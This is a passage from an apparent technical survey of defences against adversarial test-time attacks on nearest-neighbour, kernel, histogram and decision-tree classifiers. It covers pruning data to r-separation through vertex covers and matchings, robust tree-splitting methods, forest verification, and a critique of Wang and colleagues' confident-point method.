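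Dorit Hochbaum's method deletes the examples with value 1 and keeps those with value 0. Among the examples with value ½, it keeps the largest class and deletes the others. No conflicts remain, because the kept examples with value ½ all have the same label, and a conflict between two examples with value 0, or between one with value 0 and one with value ½, would violate the constraint.

Suppose the linear program gives n₁ examples the value 1 and h examples the value ½. Its minimum is n₁ + h/2, which can't exceed the size of the smallest deletion. The method deletes at most n₁ + (1 − 1/C)·h examples, because it keeps the largest of the C classes among the h examples, and that class has at least h/C of them. This is at most 2 − 2/C times the smallest deletion. The factor is 1 for two classes, so the method is exact in that case. It is 4/3 for three classes and 1.8 for ten.

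The exact two-class algorithm can solve the linear program, so no separate solver is needed. It runs on a graph with two copies of every example. For each conflict between i and j, an edge connects the first copy of i to the second copy of j, and another connects the first copy of j to the second copy of i. This graph is bipartite, so the algorithm finds its minimum vertex cover. An example's value in the linear program's solution is half the number of its copies in that cover.

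The rounding step can remove whole classes from regions where conflicts are dense. Applying it separately to each connected group of undecided examples is at least as good, because different groups can then keep different classes. Kashaev and Schäfer instead propose deleting a set of undecided examples to make the graph bipartite, then solving the remainder exactly. With three classes, that set can be one whole class of undecided examples. Their approximation factor is then 1 + 1/ρ, where 2ρ − 1 is the length of the shortest odd cycle after merging the deleted set into one vertex. This factor is 1.5 if the merged graph contains a triangle, which is worse than 4/3, but it approaches 1 as the shortest odd cycle gets longer.

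Kashaev and Schäfer cite results that, for general graphs, it is NP-hard to guarantee an approximation factor below 1.36, and that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed factor below 2 if the unique games conjecture, an unproven but widely used assumption, is true. These limits apply to pruning when the distances can be arbitrary and the number of classes is unlimited, because every graph can then occur as a conflict graph. They don't automatically apply when there are only a few classes or when the points lie in the plane.

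### Stopping the matching early

With two classes and a large dataset, computing the exact matching may be the slow part. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Duan and Pettie that finds a nearly maximum matching in time proportional to the number of conflicts. But pruning requires a vertex cover, and a nearly maximum matching doesn't automatically give a nearly minimum one.

König's construction still gives a valid cover when the matching is smaller than the maximum, but the cover can be much larger than necessary. Suppose one mislabelled plus conflicts with 100 minus examples, and there are 99 separate conflicting pairs. The smallest deletion removes 100 examples, the mislabelled plus and one from each pair. A matching of only the 99 pairs is 99% of the maximum size. The walks then start at the mislabelled plus and reach all 100 of its neighbours, so the construction deletes those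 neighbours and one example from each pair, 199 in total.

*Distributed CONGEST Approximation of Weighted Vertex Covers and Matchings* (2021) notes that the approximate matching needs additional properties. *Approximate Bipartite Vertex Cover in the CONGEST Model* (2020) adapts the construction so that a matching within a fraction δ of the maximum gives a cover within a fraction of order δ of the minimum. Both papers study networks of computers that exchange short messages, but the idea also works on one machine, where stopping Hopcroft-Karp after k phases gives a suitable matching.

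At that point, every remaining augmenting path has at least 2k + 1 edges. The algorithm starts its walks from the unmatched plus examples as usual and groups the minus examples into layers by the number of steps needed to reach them. The first k layers contain only matched examples, because an unmatched one would end a shorter augmenting path. The layers don't overlap, so at least one of these k holds no more than 1/k of the matched minus examples. The algorithm stops the walks when they reach that layer, then deletes the minus examples reached so far and the plus examples not yet reached. This removes both ends of the matched pairs in that layer and one end of every other matched pair, so the deletion is at most 1 + 1/k times the minimum.

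Running ten phases therefore deletes at most 10% more examples than necessary. For a million examples, the exact algorithm needs at most about 2,000 phases.

A smaller matching can produce a solution that a maximum matching does not. In the six-point example, deleting 3 and 4.5 leaves two examples of each class, but the exact procedure never deletes that pair. The same walks do delete it if they start from a matching that contains only the pair 4.5 and 6. *Mapping Matchings to Minimum Vertex Covers* (Turner, 2020) proves that König's algorithm can find any minimum cover if it starts from the right matching.

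### Finding the conflicts

All of these algorithms require finding which examples conflict, and comparing every pair is feasible for a million examples. With 25 features, the 250 billion distances take roughly 20 trillion elementary operations, which a current graphics processor can do in minutes. A hundred million examples would take 10,000 times as long.

With few features, a grid avoids most comparisons between examples. If the cells are cubes with side 2r, an example can conflict only with examples in its own cell and the adjacent ones. That makes 9 cells to check with two features, but about 850 billion with 25.

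The greedy algorithm can avoid listing all conflicts by visiting each example once and searching for the nearest remaining example with a different label. If that neighbour is within 2r, the algorithm deletes both examples. Otherwise the example will stay free of conflicts, because later steps only delete data. This takes at most n searches.

Gottlieb and colleagues speed this up further for two classes. They choose representatives so that every example is close to one of them, and keep a list of plus and minus examples for each. The greedy algorithm then looks for two representatives slightly less than the conflict distance apart and deletes a plus from one list and a minus from the other. For a fixed doubling dimension (ddim), the time is close to linear in n. However, the distance between remaining examples with different labels can be as little as 1 − 4ε/ddim times the target, where ε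 is a precision parameter. With ddim = 2 and ε = 0.03, the separation is at least 94% of the target. Starting with a target about 6.4% larger makes up for this but requires more deletions.

Approximate neighbour search carries a more serious risk than unnecessary deletion, because a missed conflict destroys the separation. Two differently labelled examples can remain very close together, with the classifier's boundary between them. Some search structures guarantee that the example they return is at most 1 + η times as far away as the true nearest one. With such a structure, deleting a pair whenever the returned distance is at most (1 + η)·2r avoids missed conflicts, because any larger distance means the true nearest neighbour is more than 2r away. Many popular search methods lack this guarantee, so a set pruned with them needs an exact check.

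If every example has a ball of radius r around it, two differently labelled examples conflict exactly when their balls touch or overlap. In the maximum-coordinate norm, the balls are cubes. *Fully Dynamic Geometric Vertex Cover and Matching* (2024) gives an algorithm for disks in the plane and cubes in any fixed dimension, including the version with two classes. As examples are added and removed, it maintains a vertex cover, which here is a set of examples whose deletion removes every conflict. The cover is at most 1 + ε times the minimum size, and the average time per change grows as a power of log n. This would suit a training set that changes every day.

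The constants are a problem, though. For two sets of disks, *Fast Static and Dynamic Approximation Algorithms for Geometric Optimization Problems* (2024) gives a time per change proportional to 1/ε⁷ times a power of log n. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁷ is 10 million. Even ignoring the logarithms, comparing all pairs would be faster for up to about 40 million examples.

With C > 2 classes, one can run a two-class algorithm on each pair of classes and delete every example that any run deletes. Each example belongs to C − 1 pairs, so if every run is exact, together they delete at most C − 1 times the minimum. For three classes this bound is a factor of 2, no better than the greedy algorithm's.

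### Binary features and reduced dimensions

How meaningful a conflict graph is depends on the distance used to build it. Yang and colleagues reduce their image datasets to 25 features by principal component analysis, partly to avoid using binary features with the maximum-coordinate norm and partly because non-parametric classifiers normally work with few features. After this reduction, r no longer measures a change to the pixels.

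Each of the 25 new features is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, with squared weights that add up to 1. In Euclidean distance, this projection can bring two images closer together but never farther apart. A pixel change of size r therefore moves the reduced image by at most r, so a classifier that is robust to every change up to r in the reduced space is also robust to every pixel change up to r. However, the projection creates extra conflicts, because differently labelled images that are far apart in pixels can end up close together.

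The maximum-coordinate norm lacks this property. If all 784 weights have the same size, each is 1/28, and changing every pixel by 0.1 can shift the weighted sum by 2.8. Scaling each new feature to run from 0 to 1 changes the meaning of r again, because the same r then allows larger changes in directions where images vary more. Radii measured after this reduction aren't comparable with radii measured in pixels, and some attacks in the reduced space may not correspond to any valid image.

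When features are naturally binary, the number of features in which two inputs differ is often a better distance. An attacker can then flip at most r features, and two differently labelled examples conflict if they differ in 2r or fewer. The greedy algorithm, the linear program and the matching all work unchanged, because they use only the conflict graph.

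## What separated data guarantee for each kind of classifier

Because the attacker alters test inputs, how much pruning helps depends on how a classifier labels the points between the separated training examples. For 1-NN, a short proof shows that every kept example has a robustness radius of at least r. The other classifiers need extra conditions for a guarantee, and ordinary decision trees may not be robust even when the data is perfectly separated.

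### One nearest neighbour

If an attacker moves a kept example s with label A by at most r to a new point x′, the nearest neighbour of x′ has label A. Every kept example with a different label is more than 2r from s, so by the triangle inequality it is more than 2r − r = r from x′. Since s is at most r from x′, it is closer to x′ than any differently labelled example. The argument works for any norm and any number of classes.

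Test inputs rarely match training examples exactly. Suppose a test input x is at distance t from its nearest kept example s, with t less than r. A change to x of size r − t or less leaves it within r of s, where every input gets the label of s, so the robustness radius at x is at least r − t.

A better bound uses D, the distance from x to the nearest kept example with a different label from s. After x changes by δ, s is at most t + δ away and the differently labelled examples are at least D − δ away, so the prediction can't change while δ is below (D − t)/2. Since D is more than 2r − t, this bound is always larger than r − t.

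For example, let r = 0.1 in Euclidean distance, with an A example at (0.20, 0.50) and a B example at (0.45, 0.50). They are 0.25 apart, so pruning keeps both. A test input at (0.24, 0.53) is 0.05 from the A example and about 0.212 from the B example. The simple bound gives a radius of 0.05 and the better one gives 0.081. The actual boundary is the vertical line at 0.325, so the true radius is 0.085.

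These bounds also apply to wrong predictions. For example, any deleted example within r of a kept example with the opposite label gets the kept example's label.

The simple bound is useful only if t is small, which requires dense data. Suppose n examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, with each feature running from 0 to 1. In the maximum-coordinate norm, a ball of radius t is a cube with volume (2t)^d, so on average one example lies within t of an input when t is about ½·n^(−1/d). With 10,000 examples and two features, t is about 0.005, and at r = 0.1 the bound is 0.095. With 25 features, t is about 0.35, which is larger than r, so the bound guarantees no robustness. Reducing t to 0.05 would take about 10^25 examples. Real data usually lie in a small part of the cube, so t is smaller in practice, but deleting examples increases it.

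A 1-NN classifier can still be robust when t exceeds r. If t is 0.35 and D is 0.55, the better bound guarantees a radius of 0.1. The inputs closest to a given training example form a convex region with flat sides. Yang and colleagues use this to compute the exact radius by measuring the distance from the input to each region with a different label and taking the smallest. For k-NN the number of regions can grow as n^k, so they search only a few regions near the input. This gives only an upper limit on the radius, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) tentatively describes its method as the first to compute either the exact radius or a lower bound for these classifiers.

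### More than one neighbour

k-NN needs more than one nearby example with the right label. Wang and colleagues use the condition that, for every altered input within r of the original, more than half of the altered input's k nearest neighbours have the label predicted at the original. On separated data, this holds around an example if enough other examples with the same label are close to it.

Suppose more than k/2 kept examples with label A, including s itself, lie within distance q of s. If an attacker moves s by δ, these examples are all within q + δ of the new point, while every differently labelled example is more than 2r − δ away. The A examples therefore win the vote as long as δ is at most r − q/2. For a test input at distance t from s, the radius is at least r − t − q/2. With k = 5, r = 0.1 and three A examples within 0.04 of each other, each has a radius of at least 0.08.

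k-NN mislabels a group of fewer than k/2 examples surrounded by the other class, however wide the gap between them. Suppose k = 5 and two A examples lie close together, with only B examples around them, the nearest 0.5 away. The data are r-separated for any r below 0.25, so pruning at such an r deletes nothing. But the five nearest neighbours of either A example are two A's and three B's, so the classifier labels both A examples as B. Widening the gap doesn't change this, because k-NN counts neighbours without weighting them by distance.

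If the two examples are a rare but genuine type of case, 5-NN gets that type wrong by outvoting them. Outvoting helps if both are mislabelled, because pruning can't remove examples that nothing conflicts with, and 1-NN would build a stable region around the error. Pruning can also leave a group too small to win the vote. Three A examples are enough for k = 5, but if one of them conflicts with B examples and pruning deletes it, the other two are outvoted. It therefore makes sense to choose k after pruning. A large k mainly helps to average out conflicting labels, and pruning has already removed many of those. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that on separated distributions even k = 1 is enough in the large-sample limit.

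### Kernels must fall off fast enough

A kernel classifier weights each example's vote in proportion to K(distance/h), where K is a decreasing function and h is the bandwidth. Distant examples have small weights, but there may be thousands of them.

Suppose an altered input is at distance a from one example of A and at a larger distance b from N examples of B. The classifier is sure to output A if K(a/h) is more than N·K(b/h). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require that, for every constant c > 1, the ratio K(cu)/K(u) approaches zero as u grows. Under this condition, a small enough h satisfies the inequality for any N, because reducing h increases a/h while b/a stays the same, which makes each distant vote negligible compared with the near one.

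The Gaussian kernel K(u) = exp(−u²) meets the condition. Its ratio for the two distances is exp(−(b² − a²)/h²), so the A example outweighs the other class if h² is less than (b² − a²)/ln N. If r = 0.1 and an attacker moves a kept example by 0.08, the altered input is still more than 0.12 from any example of the other class. With 10,000 examples of the other class, any h below about 0.029 is small enough. A wider kernel may still work, but this argument does not prove it.

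Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that some condition on the kernel K is necessary with an example that places 10% of the data at −1, with label −1, and 90% at +1, with label +1. Their kernel stops falling at u = 0.2, so every example farther away than 0.2·h has the same weight, about 0.96. When h is small, an attacker who moves an input from −1 to −0.7 puts it farther than 0.2·h from both groups. All examples then have equal votes, so the larger group outvotes the smaller one nine to one and the input is misclassified. Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 is therefore at most 90%, even though the groups are 2 apart.

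The paper describes this classifier as accurate in the limit but not robust. However, its plain accuracy is only 90%, because it misclassifies the input at −1. At that input, the examples at −1 have a total weight of 0.1 × 1, while the examples at +1 have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.96.

With the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u), the smaller group's vote at −1 is 0.1 and the larger group's is 0.9/(1 + 2/h), so the prediction there is correct once h is below 0.25. As h shrinks further, the ratio of the two votes at a distance a from the smaller group approaches 0.1/a to 0.9/(2 − a). These are equal at a = 0.2, so the boundary approaches −0.8. Plain accuracy is 100%, but robust accuracy at radius 0.3 stays at 90% however small h becomes. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary would move to the midpoint at 0.

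### Histograms and their empty cells

A histogram classifier can fail even when every cell that contains data has the right label. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example has a single feature, with positive inputs spread evenly over [0, ¼) and negative inputs over (½, 1]. The two classes are 0.25 apart, so the data is r-separated at r = 0.1.

With enough data, the classifier splits [0, 1] at ½ and then splits the left half at ¼. The cell from ¼ to ½ stays empty however much data is added, so the classifier never splits it and gives it the default label, which is negative. An attacker can push any positive input above 0.15 into this cell with a change of at most 0.1, and 40% of the positive inputs are above 0.15. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, as the paper reports. If the inputs are spread evenly over both intervals, only a third are positive and robust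 accuracy is about 0.87.

More training data can make a histogram classifier less robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested 1-NN and the histogram on two interlocking half-moons without noise, at an attack radius of 0.1 in the maximum-coordinate norm. As the training set grew, the robust accuracy of 1-NN approached 1, while that of the histogram fell towards 0.5. They suggest that as the histogram's cells shrink, more empty cells appear next to the positive examples, and these are all labelled negative.

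Separation does prevent the other kind of failure, where the attacker pushes a kept A example into a cell that contains B data. If the cells have side s and the attacker moves the example by at most r, some B example in that cell is within s of the new point, and so within r + s of the original. Separation makes this impossible if s is at most r. With cells this small, all failures therefore come from the default label. Giving inputs in empty cells the label of the nearest kept example would fix the one-feature example, because it moves the boundary to 0.375, which is 0.125 from both classes.

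### A tree can split right next to a training example

Ordinary training scores each possible split of a decision tree by how well it separates the labels, regardless of how close the threshold is to the nearest example. The tree may therefore separate two examples using a feature in which they are almost equal, even when they are far apart in another.

Suppose a dataset has two features, each running from 0 to 1, and five training examples, three labelled A and two labelled B. Two A examples are near the bottom of the square, one on the left and one almost exactly halfway across. The third is near the top on the left. The two B examples are also near the top, one just right of the middle and one far to the right. The closest pair with different labels is 0.21 apart in the maximum-coordinate norm, so the data are r-separated at r = 0.1 and pruning deletes nothing.

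| Example | Label | Radius with one vertical split | Radius with two splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.20) | A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.49, 0.10) | A | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| (0.30, 0.95) | A | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| (0.51, 0.80) | B | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| (0.80, 0.90) | B | 0.30 | 0.395 |

A vertical line at 0.5 classifies all five examples correctly, and no other single split does, so a standard tree makes that split and stops. Two of the examples are 0.01 from the line, so robust accuracy at radius 0.1 is 3/5. A more robust tree first splits horizontally at 0.5, labels the bottom half A, and splits the top half vertically at 0.405. It also classifies every example correctly, and all five have a robustness radius above 0.1. The two examples next to the vertical line are 0.7 apart in height, a gap the standard tree never uses.

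A random forest can have the same problem. Its prediction is stable if more than half of its trees are stable, but if most trees split at nearly the same bad threshold, the vote doesn't help.

For a tree, the relevant separation is in the maximum-coordinate norm, because a tree compares single features with thresholds. Data pruned to a Euclidean distance of 0.2 can still contain two examples that differ by only 0.04 in each of 25 features. Any threshold that separates those two examples is within 0.02 of at least one of them.

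### What separation does guarantee for trees

Some decision tree always fits separated data, although the usual training algorithms may not find it. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, prove that for r-separated data with d features between −1 and 1, there is a tree of depth at most 6d/r with no training errors. They place thresholds at regular intervals of less than 2r along every feature. Two examples with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature, so at least one threshold falls between them. A tree that tests every threshold therefore never puts both in the same leaf. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

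The paper adds that this tree is clearly robust at the training examples, but the proof covers only training errors. The leaves are the cells of a grid, and most of them may be empty, as in a histogram. If an empty cell next to an A example has label B, a tiny change to that example can alter the prediction.

Giving each cell the label of the kept example nearest to its centre solves this. If each cell has side s, an attacker who moves an example labelled A by at most r − s/2 reaches a cell whose centre is at most r from that example. All kept examples with other labels are more than r from that centre, so the cell has label A. Every kept example therefore has a radius of at least r − s/2. With two features between 0 and 1, r = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the tree has 400 leaves and guarantees a radius of 0.075. A binary search along each feature finds the right leaf in ten tests in total.

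With ten features, the same grid has about 10^13 cells. Merging cells often makes the tree smaller, but Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that it can't always make the tree small. Their counterexample contains every point whose d features are all −1 or +1, labelled by whether the number of +1s is odd or even. Until a tree has tested all d features, every node contains equally many examples of both labels, so any prediction there is right only half the time. A tree that is right with probability 0.5 + γ needs at least γ·2^d nodes. For 60% accuracy with 30 features, that is over 100 million nodes, even though differently labelled examples are 2 apart, the full range of a feature.

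To get small robust models, the paper makes the stronger assumption that the data is linearly separable with margin γ. This means that some weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values add up to 1, is at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one. Under this assumption, a standard tree no longer has to grow with the number of features, but it still may not be robust.

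Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore train a risk score instead. It is a list of conditions such as "feature 3 is at least 0.4", and the prediction is positive if at least half of them hold. They first flip the sign of features where necessary, so that larger values always count towards the positive label. Raising a feature's value can then never change a prediction from positive to negative.

Before training, their algorithm lowers every feature of each positive example by τ and raises every feature of each negative example by τ. If the model classifies a lowered positive example correctly, it also gives the positive label to every input whose features are all at least as large. That includes every input within τ of the original example, and the same argument works in reverse for negative examples. A shift of τ = γ/2 leaves half of the margin, so the data stay linearly separable and the model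 can still learn them.

The guaranteed radius is γ/2, which can be tiny. Across the paper's 13 datasets, γ ranges from 0.000002 to 0.33 once the examples that prevent linear separation are removed, and the largest values come from datasets with mostly binary features. For a breast-cancer dataset, γ is 0.0003, so the guaranteed radius is 0.00015. In the same dataset, differently labelled examples are at least 0.11 apart without any deletions, so 1-NN has a guaranteed radius of about 0.055 at its training examples.

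### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Robust splitting changes how a tree scores its splits and leaves the training data unchanged. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) choose the split with the best score after the worst possible attack. For a threshold η on one feature, an attacker who can change that feature by up to ε can move only the examples between η − ε and η + ε across the threshold. Chen and colleagues call these examples the ambiguity set. The robust score is the lowest score the attacker can cause by sending each of them left or right.

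Information gain, a common score, measures in bits how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. For the five examples above, without an attack, the vertical split at 0.5 gains 0.97 bits and the horizontal split gains 0.42. With ε = 0.1, the two examples beside the vertical line are ambiguous, and swapping them cuts the vertical split's gain to 0.02. The horizontal split has no ambiguous examples, so its gain stays at 0.42. The robust criterion therefore chooses the horizontal split first and then the vertical one at 0.405, which produces the better tree in the table.

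With m ambiguous examples, the attacker has 2^m options, and finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. For information gain, Chen and colleagues approximate it by moving examples until the share of each class on the left is as nearly equal as possible. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, they try only four options:

- leave all ambiguous examples where they are
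- send them all to the left
- send them all to the right
- swap the two sides

The method rates each split by the lowest of the four scores. This takes constant time per threshold, but the true worst case can be lower, so the method can overrate a split. In experiments, robust splitting consistently increased the size of the change an attack needed.

Robust splitting has no general guarantee either, because it still builds the tree greedily. In the odd-or-even dataset, every first split has zero gain with or without an attack, so the criterion provides no basis for choosing one.

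Other methods track the attack's effects further down the tree. GROOT, the algorithm in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes how many ambiguous examples an attacker would want on each side. It then moves randomly chosen ambiguous examples across the threshold to match those numbers, so later splits train on data already altered by the attack. *Treant* (2019) replaces one leaf at a time with the split that most reduces the loss under attack.

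These methods differ greatly in training time. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared them on six datasets in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. On a wine dataset with just 178 examples, GROOT trained in 0.4 seconds and Treant took about nine minutes. They also measured how large an attack must be to change about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. On the larger or more complex datasets, the required size tended to shrink as the trees got deeper, while the number of trees made little difference. The effect of depth fits the five-example case, since each extra level adds thresholds that may lie close to an example.

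Retraining on attacked copies may work better for trees than for 1-NN, because a leaf can contain enough good examples to outvote a few bad ones. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set and retrained XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. Plain accuracy fell by only 0.001. Under attack, accuracy was 0.32 for changes of up to 0.167 and 0.07 for changes of up to 0.3. The attack was a random search, so these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy.

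Another option is to train many good trees and pick a robust one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of small trees that are almost as accurate as the best one. In its experiment, changes designed to fool the best tree often failed on trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's. But an attacker who knows which tree is in use could target that one instead.

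### Checking a forest

Without a general guarantee, a user has to check the trained model. This is easy for a single tree, since each leaf is a box and an input's robustness radius is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Checking a forest is NP-hard, because the attacker can cross thresholds in many trees at once. Gerlach and colleagues found that forests trained with GROOT or robust splitting took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train.

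*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this by restricting which forests the training can produce. In a large-spread forest, thresholds in different trees are far enough apart that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) requires a spread of more than twice the attacker's budget, the same factor of two as in r-separated data, but applied to thresholds instead of examples. An attack on the forest then splits into independent attacks on single trees, so robustness can be checked in polynomial time. The 2023 paper builds such forests by pruning ordinary ones, and reports a limited loss of accuracy and usually better robustness.

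## Other rules for choosing which points to delete or relabel

Adversarial pruning gives every example equal weight and uses no other evidence about which labels are right. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues proposed a defense for 1-NN that first looks for labels that many neighbours share. Older deletion rules aimed to improve speed or accuracy, and the best known tends to keep the examples that make 1-NN fragile. For trees, another option is to keep all the data and relabel the leaves.

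### Keeping the examples that their neighbours confirm

Wang and colleagues write r for the whole separation distance. With r as the attack radius and 2r as the separation, their method for two classes works as follows:

1. For each training example, take the average label (0 or 1) of the k nearest training examples, where k = 3·ln(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is above ½ + Δ or below ½ − Δ, the majority label is the example's confident label. Otherwise it has none.
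2. Mark an example if its own label equals its confident label and every training example within 2r has that same confident label.
3. Find the largest subset that contains every marked example and in which differently labelled examples are more than 2r apart.
4. Run 1-NN on that subset.

Δ sets how clear a majority must be, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Step 2 uses the neighbours' confident labels rather than their original labels, so one mislabelled example among many good ones doesn't stop the good ones from being marked. Step 3 then deletes the mislabelled example because it conflicts with the marked ones.

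Two marked examples never conflict. If a marked example labelled A were within 2r of a marked example labelled B, step 2 would require the second example's confident label to be A, but it is B. Step 3 is therefore always possible. It deletes every unmarked example that conflicts with a marked one, then uses matching, as in adversarial pruning, to find the smallest set of remaining unmarked examples to delete. If step 2 marks nothing, the method is the same as adversarial pruning.

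The vote needs many neighbours. Wang and colleagues set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1 in their experiments. With 2,000 training examples, this makes k about 157, and more than 95% of those neighbours must agree. A smaller Δ allows a weaker majority but requires more neighbours. At Δ = 0.05 and a million examples, k is about 20,000.

### A boundary that depends on chance

Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset, as adversarial pruning does, but rejected the idea because this subset "has poor stability properties even for large n". They give no proof or example, but an example is easy to construct.

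Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label A below 0.5 and B above, and no wrong labels. At r = 0.05, pruning has to leave a gap of more than 0.1 between the classes. The gap can start anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5, and every choice deletes about a tenth of the data. Random differences in how many examples fall on each side determine which choice deletes the fewest, so the 1-NN boundary can end up anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. More data doesn't help, because the difference between the choices behaves like a random walk, whose lowest point tends to be near one of its ends. For any large sample, there is about a 41% chance that the boundary lies within 0.01 of either 0.45 or 0.55.

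The objection is correct about the subset, but it matters less for robust accuracy, which is 90% at this radius wherever the boundary falls in that range. Plain accuracy varies with the boundary's position, from 95% to 100%.

Marking doesn't solve the problem here either. It protects the A examples below about 0.4 and the B examples above about 0.6, but the largest separated subset already kept those. The gap can still start anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5.

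### When the two rules disagree

Marking does change the result when a region has a weak majority and is fairly narrow. Suppose the attack radius is 0.05 and inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Between 0.3 and 0.7, 60% of the examples have label A and 40% have label B. Everywhere else, all examples have label B.

The largest separated subset keeps only B examples. Deleting every A removes 24% of the data. Keeping the A examples in the middle would mean deleting all the B examples among them and leaving a gap on each side, which removes at least 28%. With a small enough Δ and enough data, the confident-point method marks the A examples between about 0.4 and 0.6 and so has to keep them. The 1-NN boundaries are then at 0.35 and 0.65. With a very large training set, the results are:

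| Training set for 1-NN | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81% | 50% |
| Largest separated subset | 76% | 76% |
| Confident-point method | 82% | 72% |

The confident-point method comes closer to the most accurate classifier, which predicts A between 0.3 and 0.7 and is 84% accurate. Adversarial pruning does not predict A in that region because defending it at this radius would lose more correct predictions than it gains. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that their rule approaches a different and more appropriate limit.

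### The guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is robust in places where ordinary 1-NN is not. Their theorem applies to an input x if two conditions hold. First, the same label must be the likelier one, by a margin of more than Δ, at every point within 2r + τ of x and slightly beyond, where τ is a small distance. Second, enough of the data must lie within τ of x. The required share is on the order of (d·log n + log(1/δ))/n, so it shrinks as the training set grows. If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, a marked example with the likelier label lies within τ of x.

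Every kept example with another label is more than 2r from that marked example, so the earlier bound for 1-NN gives x a robustness radius of at least r − τ. The published theorem gives twice as much, 2r − 2τ in this notation, but the example above contradicts it. An input just above 0.40 is about 0.1 from the nearest B-majority region, so it meets the conditions for a very small τ. The theorem would give it a radius of almost 0.1, but the boundary at 0.35 is only about 0.05 away.

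The proof also has a smaller gap. It shows that the average vote very probably falls on the right side of ½, but step 1 requires the average to pass ½ + Δ. Using a margin of 2Δ instead of Δ in the first condition fixes this and makes no difference in the limit, where Δ shrinks to zero.

The theorem is still useful with these corrections. Ordinary 1-NN has a robustness radius near zero wherever labels are mixed, no matter how rare the wrong labels are. The confident-point method tolerates mixed labels as long as one label has a clear majority. But the theorem guarantees a radius of r only at points about 2r or more from the region where the other label is more likely, while the most accurate classifier has that radius at points r away.

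### Tests on half-moons, digits and abalone

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- two noisy half-moons with two features, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test examples
- MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 training and 500 test images of each
- the abalone data, with seven features, 500 training examples and 100 test examples

They compared it with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of 1-NN retrained on attacked copies. For each defense, they chose the radius that gave the best validation accuracy under the strongest attack.

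In one attack, the attacker knew the training set and moved each test input straight towards the nearest training example with another label. In another, the attacker trained a smooth kernel classifier on the same data and followed its gradient. In the other two, the attacker could only query the classifier, so they trained a kernel or neural-network copy of it and attacked the copy. All of these attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the measured accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy.

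When the attacker knew the training set, the confident-point method beat all three alternatives at every attack size on the half-moons and the abalone data. On the digits, it was slightly worse for small changes and better for large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the digits and the other two datasets to density, since 2,000 images are few for 784 pixels. At a Euclidean size of 3, the largest changes shown, the effective attacks produced digits that people also find ambiguous.

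The paper shows most results only as curves, but its figures for the attackers' copies make it possible to estimate how much the defense reduced plain accuracy on the digits. A neural-network copy of the defended classifier was 94.8% accurate and gave the same label as the classifier on 98.7% of test images, so the defended classifier was between 93.5% and 96.1% accurate. By the same reasoning, ordinary 1-NN was at least 98.2% accurate, so the defense lowered plain accuracy by at least two percentage points.

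It is less clear how much the marking contributed. With 500 abalone examples, k is about 137, more than a quarter of the training set. Labels in that dataset are so mixed that probably few examples have 95% agreement among that many neighbours, so the largest separated subset may have produced most of the effect. The experiments didn't test that subset alone. Yang and colleagues later compared both rules on nine datasets.

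### Condensing keeps the examples that cause trouble

The oldest deletion rules were meant to make 1-NN faster. Angiulli (2007) traces them to Peter Hart, who in 1968 introduced the training-set-consistent subset, on which 1-NN still gives every original training example its own label. Hart's condensed nearest-neighbour rule starts with one example and goes through the others, adding any that 1-NN on the current subset mislabels. It stops when a full pass adds nothing. *The reduced nearest neighbor rule* (Gates, 1972) modifies this procedure by then removing any example that the subset can lose while staying consistent.

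Both rules delete examples deep inside a class, because their neighbours already give them the right label. In *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Derrac, Herrera and colleagues write that condensing methods in general are meant to keep the points closest to the decision boundary. Adversarial pruning tends to delete those boundary points.

The eight-example dataset from the first section shows the effect. The examples at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35 are labelled A, the one at 0.15 is mislabelled B, and those at 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 are correctly labelled B. Hart's rule, applied from left to right, starts by keeping 0.05. It adds 0.15 because the nearest kept example is an A, then 0.25 because the nearest is now the mislabelled B, and finally 0.65. It deletes the other four. Gates's rule can't remove any more.

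| Rule | Examples kept | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | all eight | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Condensed or reduced | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 | 87.5% | 56.25% |
| Adversarial pruning | all except 0.15 | 100% | 100% |

Condensing kept the wrong label and both of its neighbours, so the island between 0.10 and 0.20 remains. It also deleted the A example at 0.35, which moved the main boundary from 0.5 to 0.45 and put the A inputs above 0.35 within reach of an attacker.

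The first problem arises because a consistent subset has to give the mislabelled example its wrong label, and normally only that example can do so. A more careful rule could keep every example whose region borders a region with another label, but that would leave the 1-NN boundary unchanged, so the classifier would be no more robust.

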